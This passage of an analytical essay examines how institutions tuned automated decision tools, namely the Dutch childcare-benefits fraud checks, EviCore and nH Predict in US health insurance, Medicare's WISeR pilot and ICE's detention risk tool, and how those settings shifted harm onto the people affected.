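Even if the 80% figure had been right, it would have been a weak reason to stop everyone's allowance. Under the public's formula described earlier, acting on a case that is 80% likely to be true is justified only if a wrong decision does at most four times as much harm as a correct one does good. A family that wrongly loses its allowance may have to give up childcare and, as a result, a job. The 80% also described the group, not any one parent. The department could have found out which cases were true by checking each family before stopping payments.

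The results of the checks also could not have tested the assumption properly. According to a Social Affairs project plan from early 2014, about 80% of childminding agencies had no timesheets. Inspectors who treated every missing document as a failure would have found many "bad" parents almost anywhere, whether or not there was any fraud.

The best-known investigation, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency called Dadim. On 10 April 2014 the department decided to stop the allowances of about 302 parents, without recording adequate reasons. The CAF did not inspect the agency until late May. Afterwards, the tax administration discussed the case with fraud investigators and prosecutors, who together concluded there was no evidence of fraud at Dadim. The 80/20 assumption implied that about 60 of the 302 parents were innocent from the start. The CAF's investigations of childcare providers hardly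 ever led to criminal proceedings, though the department often stopped the parents' payments.

Parliament knew little of this. Weekers had told it that stricter checks might delay payments to law-abiding claimants, but stopping payments to entire groups went much further. The managers agreed to inform politicians about the 80/20 assumption, but the item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared. No document shows that anyone carried it out.

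Parents with a large debt could normally ask for a repayment plan that matched their income, and after two years they no longer had to make payments on any remaining balance. The department refused this to people it judged guilty of malice or gross negligence, who had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments. For the invented family, that would be €480 a month. Between 2012 and 2019 the department applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. A later random check found that 94% of these decisions were unjustified by the standards of 2020. The 94% includes cases where staff had failed to record or explain their reasons, so some of those people may not have been blameless.

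The standard of proof for this label may have fallen further. In February 2016 an official memo proposed applying it without any check to every parent who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. Amnesty International treats this as the department's practice, but the Dutch House of Representatives could not establish what happened to the proposal. Enbergs and colleagues explain that staff at the debt collection centre also mistook a ticked box in a file for proof of fraud and denied the person a payment plan, although the box meant only that someone should look at the case again.

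### How much the business case explains

Officials gave reasons for several of the changes, and only one of those reasons was the business case.

| Date | Change | Part of the system | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Full repayment for any unpaid contribution | Rules | Belief that the parents were committing fraud |
| February 2014 | Reasonable doubt enough to stop an allowance | Rules | Pressure on staff, and belief that fraud was widespread |
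| October 2018 | No more nationality indicator | Model | It no longer helped to predict errors |
| December 2018 | Six-week delay for 1,950 objections | Rules | Staff had moved to monitoring to complete the business case |

The 2018 delay in handling objections is the clearest evidence that the savings target affected how the department treated people. Agaath Cleyndert had to approve the delay on her second day as Blankestijn's successor. The employees who should have handled the objections had spent the last months of the year on monitoring instead, and this timing fits the year-end pressure that a savings target can create. The delay also shifted more of the burden of the department's mistakes onto parents, because families whose objections were correct had to wait longer for their money.

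An advisory committee on the allowances, chaired by Piet Hein Donner, blamed the business case more broadly. According to an MP at the hearings, *Omzien in verwondering 2* (Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, 2020) condemned it as an entirely inappropriate incentive that led to a form of moral corruption. Weekers replied that a business case was fine in itself but would be a perverse incentive if the department had treated it as a target. A witness at the hearings later advised against financial targets in fraud work.

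Blankestijn disagreed that the money came from pursuing fraud, testifying that it came from routine work such as rejecting incorrect applications or people with no entitlement. If so, the department could have met its target without pursuing the CAF cases. But several witnesses also described the harsh checks on parents as routine monitoring rather than fraud work, so revenue from routine work did not necessarily come from fair decisions.

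The dates are a better reason to doubt that the business case caused most of the harm. The all-or-nothing rule was already four years old when officials wrote the business case. The department stopped using group stops extensively in mid-2016, although the business case remained in force until 2019. If the savings target had been the main reason for the group stops, the department would have had a strong reason to continue them.

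The motive for lowering the standard of proof is harder to judge. The change came roughly six months after the business case and less than a year after the Bulgarian fraud, so the timing fits both explanations. The cabinet had also formed an anti-fraud committee under Prime Minister Mark Rutte, which called for a hard line and wanted a business case for every new measure. Rutte conceded that this emphasis may have made officials feel they could cross boundaries. Social Affairs had another reason to stop parents' allowances: it wanted to put bad childminding agencies out of business by cutting off their income.

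The evidence suggests that the business case took staff away from correcting mistakes and made lenient rules more expensive to adopt. Political pressure and the court rulings would probably have produced most of the harsh treatment without the business case. Amnesty International goes further, arguing that the department had an incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not its accusations were correct. That overstates the case, since a target of breaking even gives the department little reason to go on once it has met the target.

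### Fines, a second inquiry and compensation

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). In April 2022 it fined the ministry a further €3.7 million over a blacklist of possible fraudsters. DutchNews (2022) reported that the second fine was larger because the blacklist covered more than allowances and so included more people.

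A second parliamentary inquiry looked at fraud policy across government. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service*, its remit included discriminatory risk profiles and the role of parliament itself. Its first conclusion, in the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), was that wrong choices in designing, introducing, applying and amending laws had laid the basis for much of the misery. (The Tweede Kamer is the House of Representatives, and the title means "Blind to people and the law".)

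The second inquiry also blamed others besides the tax administration. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* reports that the committee criticised MPs for voting for bad laws and the Council of State for approving full repayment even after the consequences were known. The committee also found that the press had hyped the Bulgarian fraud when the reality was far more nuanced. These findings support the view that savings were only one of several pressures on the department.

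The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which the government created partly in response to the childcare benefits scandal, has recommended halting data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until there are safeguards, NL Times reports. The Netherlands now also has a public register of government algorithms.

Compensation began with the parents in CAF 11, and 280 of the 287 had received it by 24 December 2019. The government later promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. It initially expected several thousand victims, but 44,000 people received compensation. When the Tweede Kamer debated the second inquiry's report, the inquiry's committee said that it had not studied the compensation scheme, but that payments were going badly and the cost ran into billions.

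An investigation by the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 were not really victims (described in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). NRC relied on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. At €30,000 each, those 20,000 would have received at least €600 million.

If NRC is right, the mistake came from a standard of proof that was too low in the parents' favour. The government treated a parent as a victim if the department had stopped the allowance without first sending a letter, because that parent had had no chance to respond. Officials warned from the beginning that records showed many of these parents had received letters. The ministry assumed the records were incomplete and believed parents who said no letter had come. Earlier in 2026, government auditors confirmed that the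 records were accurate.

The government had a decent reason to believe the parents. It had spent years demanding documents from people who could not produce them, and refusing genuine victims would have harmed them again. But officials could have used the records to separate many of the strong claims from the weak ones, and the responsible politicians blocked them from doing so. A letter in the file would not have settled every case, since it shows only that a parent had a chance to respond, not that the department was right to stop the allowance. The ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings, but said it could not tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

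## Sending more requests to review: health insurance prior authorisation

Prior authorisation requires doctors to get a health insurer's approval before the insurer will pay for a treatment. It can catch unnecessary procedures and fraudulent billing, and many US insurers hire a vendor to run it. The biggest of these vendors is EviCore, which belongs to the insurer Cigna and decides on requests for about 100 million people.

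In Chicago, human review could only help a driver, because the city mailed a ticket only if both reviews found a violation. In prior authorisation, denials come from human review, because EviCore's algorithm can approve a request but cannot deny one. If the algorithm finds a problem, the request goes to nurses and doctors, who compare it with the company's medical guidelines, and only a doctor can issue a final denial. Only requests that the algorithm doesn't approve can be denied, so EviCore can raise denials by approving fewer requests automatically.

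### How the review cut-off changes denials

ProPublica and the Capitol Forum, an investigative news service, described this system in 2024. Some insiders called the algorithm "the dial". According to former employees, it gives each request a predicted chance of approval, and EviCore chooses the cut-off below which requests go to review. It could set the cut-off at 75% for fewer denials or 95% for more. Raising the cut-off makes the system stricter, unlike in fraud detection, where lowering the threshold does.

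Suppose doctors send in 1,000 requests. Of these, 100 score below 75%, and reviewers deny 40 of them. Another 300 score between 75% and 95%, and reviewers would deny 36 of them (12%). The other 600 score above 95% and need no review at either setting.

| Review cut-off | Approved automatically | Sent to review | Denied | Share of reviewed requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 900 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
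| 95% | 600 | 400 | 76 | 19% |

Denials nearly double, although the algorithm, guidelines and reviewers have not changed. The company could truthfully report that its reviewers now deny 19% of the requests they see, down from 40%.

Some of the 36 extra denials may be right, because with the cut-off at 75% the insurer pays for some treatments that a careful doctor would have refused. But reviewers also make mistakes, and a larger share of their denials will be wrong when most of the requests they review are suitable. If they catch every unsuitable request but also refuse 5% of the suitable ones, about 3 of the first 40 denials are wrong, compared with about 14 of the extra 36. The other 264 patients in the middle group have to wait for their approval.

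The cost of reviews limits how many requests an operator will send to review. If a review costs $50 and a denial saves $1,500, reviewing the extra 300 requests costs $15,000 and saves $54,000. Reviewing the last 600 would cost $30,000 and, if reviewers denied 2% of them, save only $18,000. An operator that keeps the savings would therefore leave the cut-off near 95%, whether or not the denials were correct.

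### What EviCore gains

Some insurers pay EviCore a flat rate to review requests. Under its more lucrative risk contracts, EviCore takes on the cost of the claims, so it earns more when it spends less. If an insurer has been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore brings the cost below that, EviCore keeps the difference or splits it with the insurer. A former executive told ProPublica that the margins on these contracts were "exponentially higher".

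A flat rate does not remove the incentive, because EviCore has to show savings to keep its clients. It promises insurers that for every $1 they spend on EviCore, they will pay out $3 less on medical care and other costs. Its salespeople have boasted of a 15% increase in denials. Several former employees said the company adjusted the algorithm without its clients' knowledge when savings were too small to demonstrate its value. One of them, who worked on technology, described pressure from business leaders to show enough impact "to justify the contracts with clients".

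According to one former employee, the insurers Aetna and Cigna themselves asked for "high touch" plans, which send more cases to reviewers. Aetna did not directly say whether it used such plans, and Cigna did not answer questions about them. A former sales executive said that insurers never explicitly demanded denials but asked about "controlling the spend".

EviCore would also loosen the setting at insurers' request, adjusting the algorithm to approve more requests when doctors or employers' health plans complained about high rejection rates. Neither these complaints nor a shortfall in savings is evidence about what patients need, so on these accounts commercial pressure moved the cut-off in both directions.

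A Cigna spokesperson, replying for EviCore, said that it used algorithms in some clinical programmes "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care". The company also said that reviewers decide solely on the guidelines, apply them in the same way for every client, and work separately from the teams that develop algorithms and negotiate contracts. All of this could be true even if EviCore raised the cut-off to produce savings, because a reviewer who follows the guidelines and knows nothing about the contract will still deny more requests when more arrive. One former employee disputed the claim of equal treatment, saying that executives asked for closer attention to the guidelines for a particular client "because we're not showing savings".

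Almost everyone the reporters interviewed spoke anonymously, because they still work in the industry. Five former employees agreed that EviCore could adjust the algorithm to send more requests to review, which is good evidence that it could. The evidence that EviCore made such adjustments to protect its contracts is weaker. It comes from people who worked there and is more direct than anything known about the motive for Chicago's 2.9-second rule, but the reporters do not give the date of any change, the client affected, or the cut-off before and after.

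### Why the denial rates are hard to compare

Since 2021, EviCore has turned down almost 20% of requests in Arkansas, in full or in part. The equivalent figure was about 7% in 2022 for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. The two rates are hard to compare because they cover very different requests. Insurers send EviCore their most specialised and expensive procedures, where they expect the most waste, while the Medicare Advantage figure covers mostly older patients and a wider range of care. EviCore also says that the most common reason for a denial is missing information from the doctor.

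Following one client over time would be more informative. In Vermont's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, EviCore's denial rate for cardiac imaging ranged from 6.1% in one three-month period to almost 15% in another. A changing cut-off could cause this variation, but so could a change in the mix of requests. A state spokesperson said Vermont did not consider EviCore's recommendations unfair or unsound.

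Denials are an incomplete measure because prior authorisation can also discourage doctors from submitting requests. In Vermont, cardiology requests fell by 38% in little more than a year. EviCore calls this the "sentinel effect" and says doctors learn to stop requesting inappropriate care. Doctors say the process is so hard to fight that they also give up on legitimate requests.

Specialists disagree about individual denials. EviCore twice refused a heart catheter examination for a 61-year-old man in Ohio, then approved a cheaper stress test. He died of cardiac arrest the day after the test. Of four experts ProPublica consulted, three thought the catheter examination was appropriate and one would have chosen the stress test. There is no evidence that a change in the cut-off affected his case.

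EviCore bears little of the harm when a denial is wrong. In 2024 Connecticut fined it $16,000, or roughly $200 per violation, for more than 77 violations found in a review of 196 files. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, said that arbitrarily raising or lowering the number of manual reviews did not appear to break any standard. He was more troubled by contracts that reward a reviewer for reducing payments, because the law requires an objective evaluation of each request.

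### Holding staff to a prediction: nH Predict

UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, tightened the limit on how far its staff could depart from an algorithm's prediction. Its subsidiary NaviHealth manages post-acute care, such as rehabilitation in a nursing home after a hospital stay. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients and estimates how long the patient will need to stay. Case managers then ask for more time or recommend ending payment, and a physician makes the final decision.

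Ross and Herman (2023), in a series for the health news outlet STAT, reported the targets in NaviHealth's internal documents. Case managers had to keep the total days their patients stayed within 3% of the predicted total in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. If a manager had ten patients with 100 predicted days between them, those patients could stay for a combined 103 days under the 2022 target and 101 under the 2023 target.

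One difficult case could exceed that allowance many times over. A group representing nursing homes described one to a Senate subcommittee investigating denials by Medicare Advantage insurers. nH Predict had estimated a stay of 13.2 days for a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days. If that patient had been one of the ten and stayed for the whole treatment, the other nine would have had to leave a total of 15 days early for the manager to meet the 1% target.

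The change from 3% to 1% may overstate the tightening. The 2023 target also counted patients who soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, while the 2022 document did not mention them. Including these short stays lowers the total and leaves more room for long ones.

Former employees said that managers became much stricter about following the algorithm, nH Predict, after UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth in 2020. Most spoke anonymously. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who gave her name, said NaviHealth dismissed her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. But the earlier owners had also relied on the algorithm's predictions. In 2019 an insurer that used NaviHealth stopped paying for an 85-year-old woman's nursing home care on day 17, after nH Predict had estimated a stay of 16.6 days. A judge later called that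 decision "at best, speculative".

UnitedHealth denies using the tool to deny care or giving staff incentives to do so. It says that medical directors apply Medicare's coverage criteria, and that the 1% target is one of several performance measures and does not apply to individual patients. The target did not force the company to cut off every long stay, because case managers could miss it, and those covered in an internal presentation did miss it in the summer of 2023.

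The retuning is better documented here than at EviCore, because the targets have numbers and years. UnitedHealth also clearly gained, since STAT conservatively estimated that NaviHealth saves it several hundred million dollars a year. The reason for the tighter target is less certain. The stated purpose was to "ensure appropriate utilization", and nursing homes had kept some patients too long in order to bill for them. That could justify a target, but it does not explain why staff should come within 1% of a prediction that is only an average for similar patients.

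A lawsuit in Minnesota may produce better evidence. The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the remaining claims focus on whether the company kept its promise that clinicians would make coverage decisions.

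The court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over analyses of nH Predict, documents on the savings it expected from buying NaviHealth, and performance and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The pay records could show whether anyone earned more by keeping stays short.

In May 2026 the court reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. In late September, Potter (2026) wrote in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the suit had survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information. The allegations remain unproven.

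### How Medicare pays the WISeR contractors

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, almost never required prior authorisation until January 2026. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) then began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In six states, contractors review requests for 13 services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud and waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. Most of the contractors are technology firms, and CMS encourages them to use AI. Doctors can skip the request, but the contractor then reviews the claim after treatment and before Medicare pays.

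CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out what a contractor earns when it denies a request:

payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *q*

*B* is Medicare's typical spending on the service in that area. *d* is the share of claims for the service that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, and is included so that contractors aren't paid for savings Medicare was already making. *q* is a quality multiplier of 1, 0.95 or 0.9. If *B* is $4,000 and *d* is 5%, a contractor earns nothing for an approval and $855 to $950 for a denial, rising with its quality score.

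The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that CMS nevertheless believes contractors have no incentive to deny requests and have reason to get each decision right the first time. CMS monitors denials and can cut a contractor's payments or remove it from the programme. A clinician has to confirm that a request fails Medicare's coverage criteria before the contractor can deny it on medical grounds. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the contractor loses its payment if a resubmission succeeds within 120 days or a later appeal succeeds.

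These rules make a denial less profitable if somebody challenges it successfully. A contractor still earns the full amount for a wrong denial that nobody challenges, and the quality multiplier is too weak to change that. A contractor that fell from the highest quality band to the lowest would lose 10% of its pay, but could more than recover this by increasing its paid denials by about 12%. CMS's claim therefore depends mostly on how well it monitors the contractors and whether it is willing to remove one.

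CMS places tighter limits on changes to the approval rate that exempts doctors from review. Doctors qualify for the exemption, which first took effect in July 2026, if they make at least 10 requests and have 90% of them approved. Contractors may lower the 90% requirement but cannot raise it. They have little financial reason to lower it, because they earn nothing from exempt doctors. Little is known about the AI systems behind the reviews, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the contractors have an adjustable setting like EviCore's.

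### WISeR's first results

Use of the targeted services fell as soon as WISeR began. Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University compared the six states with the rest of the country, using electronic health records from two years before the launch and six months after it. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not fall, so prior authorisation was probably the cause.

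For the injections, the reduction shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Doctors may have learned to meet the requirements, or the contractors may have sorted out their early problems. The researchers could not determine whether the care patients missed was necessary. Some of the reduction may also come from doctors who stopped requesting authorisation, as in Vermont. Those missing requests save Medicare money but earn the contractors nothing, because CMS pays them only for denials.

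Records that EFF obtained show that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. A Washington Post analysis cited by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine found that contractors in Texas initially approved 62% of requests, rising to 84% after human review, compared with 92% in Medicare Advantage nationally. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for EviCore in Arkansas, since CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste.

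In Ohio, by contrast, the contractor Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the full version was ready. A later rise in denials there could therefore come from switching on the review system, even if doctors were requesting the same care as before.

Between January and March, CMS sent letters to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable denials, as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. The New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some 23 days old, although it was supposed to decide within three days. CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. The backlogs suggest a rushed start more than profit-seeking, because a contractor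 earns nothing from a request it has not decided. The denials at Virtix are more consistent with profit-seeking under the pay formula, but nobody has shown that the company made its reviews stricter to earn more.

Delays can harm patients even when the contractor eventually approves the treatment. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, which Hanson also describes, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks. Patients had previously had the whole procedure within about two weeks. The House Appropriations Committee voted in June to bar federal money from WISeR, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The programme's current funding expires on 11 December 2026.

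## Rewriting scores and outputs: immigration detention and police face matching

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) earns nothing by detaining someone, whereas Medicare pays its WISeR contractors for each denial. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) puts the cost of detention to taxpayers at $208 per person per night. British police forces also earn nothing when face-matching software suggests a suspect. But at both ICE and the police forces, staff overrode or complained about a system that produced fewer detentions or leads than they wanted, and managers changed its settings to suit the staff.

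### How ICE's risk tool worked

ICE can hold people in civil custody while the government decides whether to deport them. The law requires it to detain some of them, including people with certain convictions. It can detain the others, release them under supervision, or release them on bond (a sum they lose if they abscond).

In 2012 ICE began using a program called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to recommend one of these outcomes, and by the end of January 2013 it was using the RCA nationwide. The program guided decisions on 350,000 to 450,000 people a year. Its official purpose was to base detention on whether a person was likely to flee or endanger the public, and many advocates for immigrants hoped it would reduce detention.

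The public knows the tool's rules because Evans and Koulish, two academics, requested them under freedom of information law. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, first said it had no relevant records. The academics sued, and the department signed a settlement the day before President Trump took office in January 2017. It eventually released more than 1,700 pages, which show 19 versions of the tool.

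The RCA calculated a public safety score and a flight risk score. The public safety score added points for criminal charges and convictions, from 2 for minor offences to 7 for crimes such as murder and kidnapping, with fewer points for most older convictions. The flight risk score added points for signs that a person might abscond, such as having broken the terms of an earlier bond, and subtracted points for ties to the community, such as a settled address. Cut-offs then determined whether each score was low, medium or high.

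A grid turned the two levels into one of four outputs: release, detain with bond, detain without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which made no recommendation. The officer running the tool noted any disagreement, and a supervisor made the final decision. Supervisors had to give a reason for departing from a recommendation, but not for their decisions in cases marked "supervisor to determine".

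The table shows the grid for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain.

| Public safety risk | Flight risk | 2012–13 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Detain with bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
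| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain without bond |
| Medium | High | Detain with bond | Detain with bond | Detain without bond |
| High | Low | Detain with bond | Detain with bond | Detain without bond |
| High | Medium | Detain with bond | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |
| High | High | Detain with bond | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |

ICE also changed the points and the cut-offs, so a person could move to a different row of the grid without doing anything new.

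### The changes of January 2014

Suppose a man has a low flight risk and his only criminal record is a two-year-old conviction for possessing cocaine. In 2013 the tool rated drug possession as a low-severity offence, worth 2 points. Scores from 0 to 4 counted as low public safety risk, so the tool recommended release.

In January 2014 ICE raised possession of drugs other than marijuana to moderate severity, worth 4 points instead of 2, and lowered the top of the low band from 4 to 3. Together, these changes made the man a medium risk, and the tool referred him to a supervisor. A reviewer who tested each change separately on his case would have found no difference, because 4 points still counted as low under the old cut-off and 2 points counted as low under the new one.

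ICE also lowered the threshold for the high band from 12 points to 9, but it made other parts of the tool more lenient. It halved the points for petty theft and illegal re-entry, and it began recommending release for people with a low public safety risk and a medium flight risk.

The lenient changes did not lead to more releases. According to figures in *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021), the share of cases in which the risk level called for release rose from about 1% in the first period to 17% in the second, before accounting for laws that require detention. Actual releases fell from 10.4% to 8.0%. The people ICE arrested may have differed between the two periods, but supervisors evidently did not feel bound by a recommendation to release.

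Some offences had carried extra weight from the start. A charge of drunk driving or domestic violence could add 7 points even without a conviction, as many as the encounter score for murder. ICE left these extra points out when it used the same record to decide how secure a person's detention facility should be. Evans and Koulish conclude that the designers knew the points reflected enforcement priorities rather than danger. They may be right, but the difference does not prove it, because a drunk driver can be dangerous on the road and harmless in a detention centre.

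### Tuning the tool to match its users

ICE found that by February 2013 supervisors were overriding the tool 25% of the time. The most common reason was that the tool recommended bond for people in expedited removal, a fast deportation process without a court hearing. Supervisors changed these recommendations to detention without bond, and within months ICE had programmed the tool to recommend detention without bond in these cases.

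Drunk driving was the second most common reason. Supervisors refused the bond the tool had recommended in about 30% of cases with a drunk driving charge or conviction. Some field offices never offered bond to these people, while others set it at $25,000. ICE had introduced the tool partly to make decisions more consistent between offices, but told staff that it did not replace local bond policy.

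In a memo on the January 2014 changes, ICE said it wanted the tool to match the agency's priorities and the decisions officers were already making. It expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". *The Human Factor*, another study of the tool, also finds that context affected both how ICE edited the algorithm and how staff applied it.

Overrides can reveal faults in the RCA. Officers know things its score left out, such as whether a person's home country is likely to take them back. If supervisors keep correcting the same mistake, the operator should fix it. But an override shows only that a supervisor disagreed with the tool, and the supervisor may be wrong.

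ICE could have tested who was right by checking how many of the people it released later missed hearings or committed crimes. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the risk factors and the later changes, but the department sent no document showing that anyone had used such results to adjust the tool. The results would still have been incomplete, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

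An operator can also easily lower the override rate without improving any decision. In an invented example, the tool handles 1,000 cases and recommends release for 200 and detention for 800. Supervisors detain 120 of the 200 and release 20 of the 800. The table shows what happens when the operator changes the tool's output for the 200.

| Output for the 200 | How supervisors treat them | Overrides in all 1,000 cases | Released from the 200 |
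|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Use their own judgement | 140 (14%) | 80 |
| Supervisor to determine | Use their own judgement | 20 (2%) | 80 |
| Detain | Use their own judgement | 100 (10%) | 80 |
| Detain | Follow the tool | 20 (2%) | 0 |

If the tool refers the 200 to supervisors, the override rate falls from 14% to 2% and everyone gets the same decision as before. If it recommends detention instead and supervisors follow it, the rate also falls to 2%, but 80 more people stay in custody. An overseer who saw only the override rate could not tell which had happened.

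### Enforcement priorities as flight risk

In November 2014 President Obama announced that immigration enforcement would concentrate on "felons, not families". The new priorities also covered people who had entered without authorisation since the start of that year. In February 2015 ICE built these priorities into the risk scores.

Entering without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points to a person's flight risk score, and the high band began at 9. Ties to the community, such as living with close family or owning property, subtracted only one point each. Someone who entered after that date and had five such ties still scored 9 and counted as a high flight risk.

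ICE also stopped counting most of the facts that bear directly on whether a person will flee. It no longer added points for a history of absconding or subtracted them for having a lawyer. A man who had entered in 2010 and once fled from a deportation order could now score as a low flight risk, while a woman who had entered in 2015 to seek asylum, and had a lawyer and a stable home, would score as a high one.

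An agency can reasonably prioritise recent arrivals when choosing whose deportation cases to pursue. But the flight risk score was supposed to be used to decide whether a particular person needed to be in custody while their case was pending. Supervisors who saw "high" on their screens might not have realised that it reflected only the date of entry.

The public safety score became more lenient in one respect, because it no longer counted most traffic offences. The change removed a weak reason for detaining immigrants, since driving without a licence is common among them in states that refuse licences to people who cannot prove their immigration status.

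The February 2015 version also stopped recommending bond for anyone. Supervisors could still set bond, but people who did not get it had to ask an immigration judge, which could keep them detained for weeks. The Obama administration had thus removed one of the tool's two recommendations for letting people out of custody before the Trump administration removed the other.

### June 2017: no more release recommendations

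On 5 June 2017, ICE removed "release" from the tool's outputs. It also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

The software could no longer recommend release for anyone, however low their scores, though it could still refer a case to a supervisor without a recommendation. The Intercept (2020) therefore exaggerated slightly when it called the software "rigged to provide only one solution: detention".

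Data in a court filing published by NYCLU (2020), a civil liberties group, show that ICE's New York office released about 16% of people between January 2013 and 5 June 2017, and set a bond for another 13%. From then until September 2019, it released under 2% and set a bond in four of 6,901 cases.

The software may not have caused all of this fall. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, found that New York officers had begun departing from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, soon after the change of president. The new version may partly have formalised what they were already doing. Comparing averages over several years cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the new administration.

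Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used a method called regression discontinuity in time to isolate what happened when the tool changed. It fits one trend to the decisions made before a date and another to those made after it, then measures the gap between the two trends on the date itself. In its simplest form, the model is

*R* = *a* + *bt* + τ*D* + *ctD*

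where *R* is the chance of release, *t* is the number of days since the change (negative before it), and *D* is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. The coefficients *a* and *b* describe the earlier trend, and *c* allows the slope to differ afterwards. The estimate of interest is τ, the sudden jump at *t* = 0.

If officers had been getting steadily stricter since February, that would appear in the slope, not the jump. The method assumes that nothing else affecting releases changed abruptly on the same date. The result would be misleading if, for example, ICE had started arresting a very different group of people that day, or if officers had known about the change and rushed cases through beforehand.

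Hausman found that the chance of release, including release on bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. Over a year with 350,000 ICE decisions, a drop of that size would mean about 17,500 fewer releases. Hausman's estimate compares decisions before and after a single date, so it is much better evidence of the software's effect than the New York figures.

Staff did little to offset the change. The tool now made many more recommendations to detain, but officers overrode them only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. These results are closest to the last row of the invented example, where supervisors follow the tool.

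Before June 2017, officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release people, but almost none of its recommendations to detain them. Human review was therefore a much weaker safeguard against wrongful detention than against wrongful release. By contrast, in one example that Hausman cites, judges using a risk tool in criminal cases overrode more than half of its recommendations to detain. He suggests that ICE officers may defer to the tool because they answer to supervisors and lack a judge's independence.

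The study cannot separate the effects of the changes that ICE made to the tool in June 2017. The cut in referrals may have mattered as much as the removal of the word "release", which attracted the most attention. In early 2013 the tool recommended release for only 0.8% of people, yet supervisors released 10%. Most of those releases must have come from cases that the tool had referred or in which supervisors had overridden its recommendation. Once the tool recommended detention in cases it would previously have referred, releasing the person required an override, which staff almost never made.

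### Detention beds and the president's order

Funding for detention beds may have been one motive for the stricter settings. From 2009 to 2017, Congress required ICE to maintain a minimum number of beds, which reached 34,000 in the final year. The law did not require ICE to fill the beds, but Evans and Koulish note that it may have encouraged the agency to do so. A bed target would work like the caseload quotas described earlier.

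The dates don't support this explanation for the 2017 change. The requirement was in force throughout the Obama-era changes, some of which made the tool more lenient, and it ended in the year that ICE stopped recommending release. In March 2019, ICE was detaining almost 50,000 adults a day, more than the average of 45,724 that Congress had recently funded. The department had already moved some $200 million from other budgets to cover detention costs, which would have been unnecessary if ICE only wanted to fill its allotted beds.

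A change of policy explains the timing better. In January 2017, President Trump signed an executive order calling for people arrested for immigration violations to be detained while their cases were pending. Removing "release" from the tool four months later was a direct way to carry out the order. Hausman also treats the software change as a policy decision to detain more people.

The order explains why ICE wanted to detain more people, but it doesn't justify using a risk score to do so. When the law allows ICE to release someone, regulations require officers to decide based on that person's danger and flight risk. A president can ask officers to be stricter in making that decision, but a tool that never recommends release doesn't help them make it.

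The tool also kept the policy hidden from people who could have challenged it, because ICE did not give its risk assessments to detainees, their lawyers, or the immigration judges who reviewed its decisions. Evans and Koulish found an error that had survived under this secrecy. The tool classed people convicted of violating a protection order as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had not listed that offence as requiring it. Those affected might have been entitled to bond, but they were told in their paperwork that they could not ask a judge for it.

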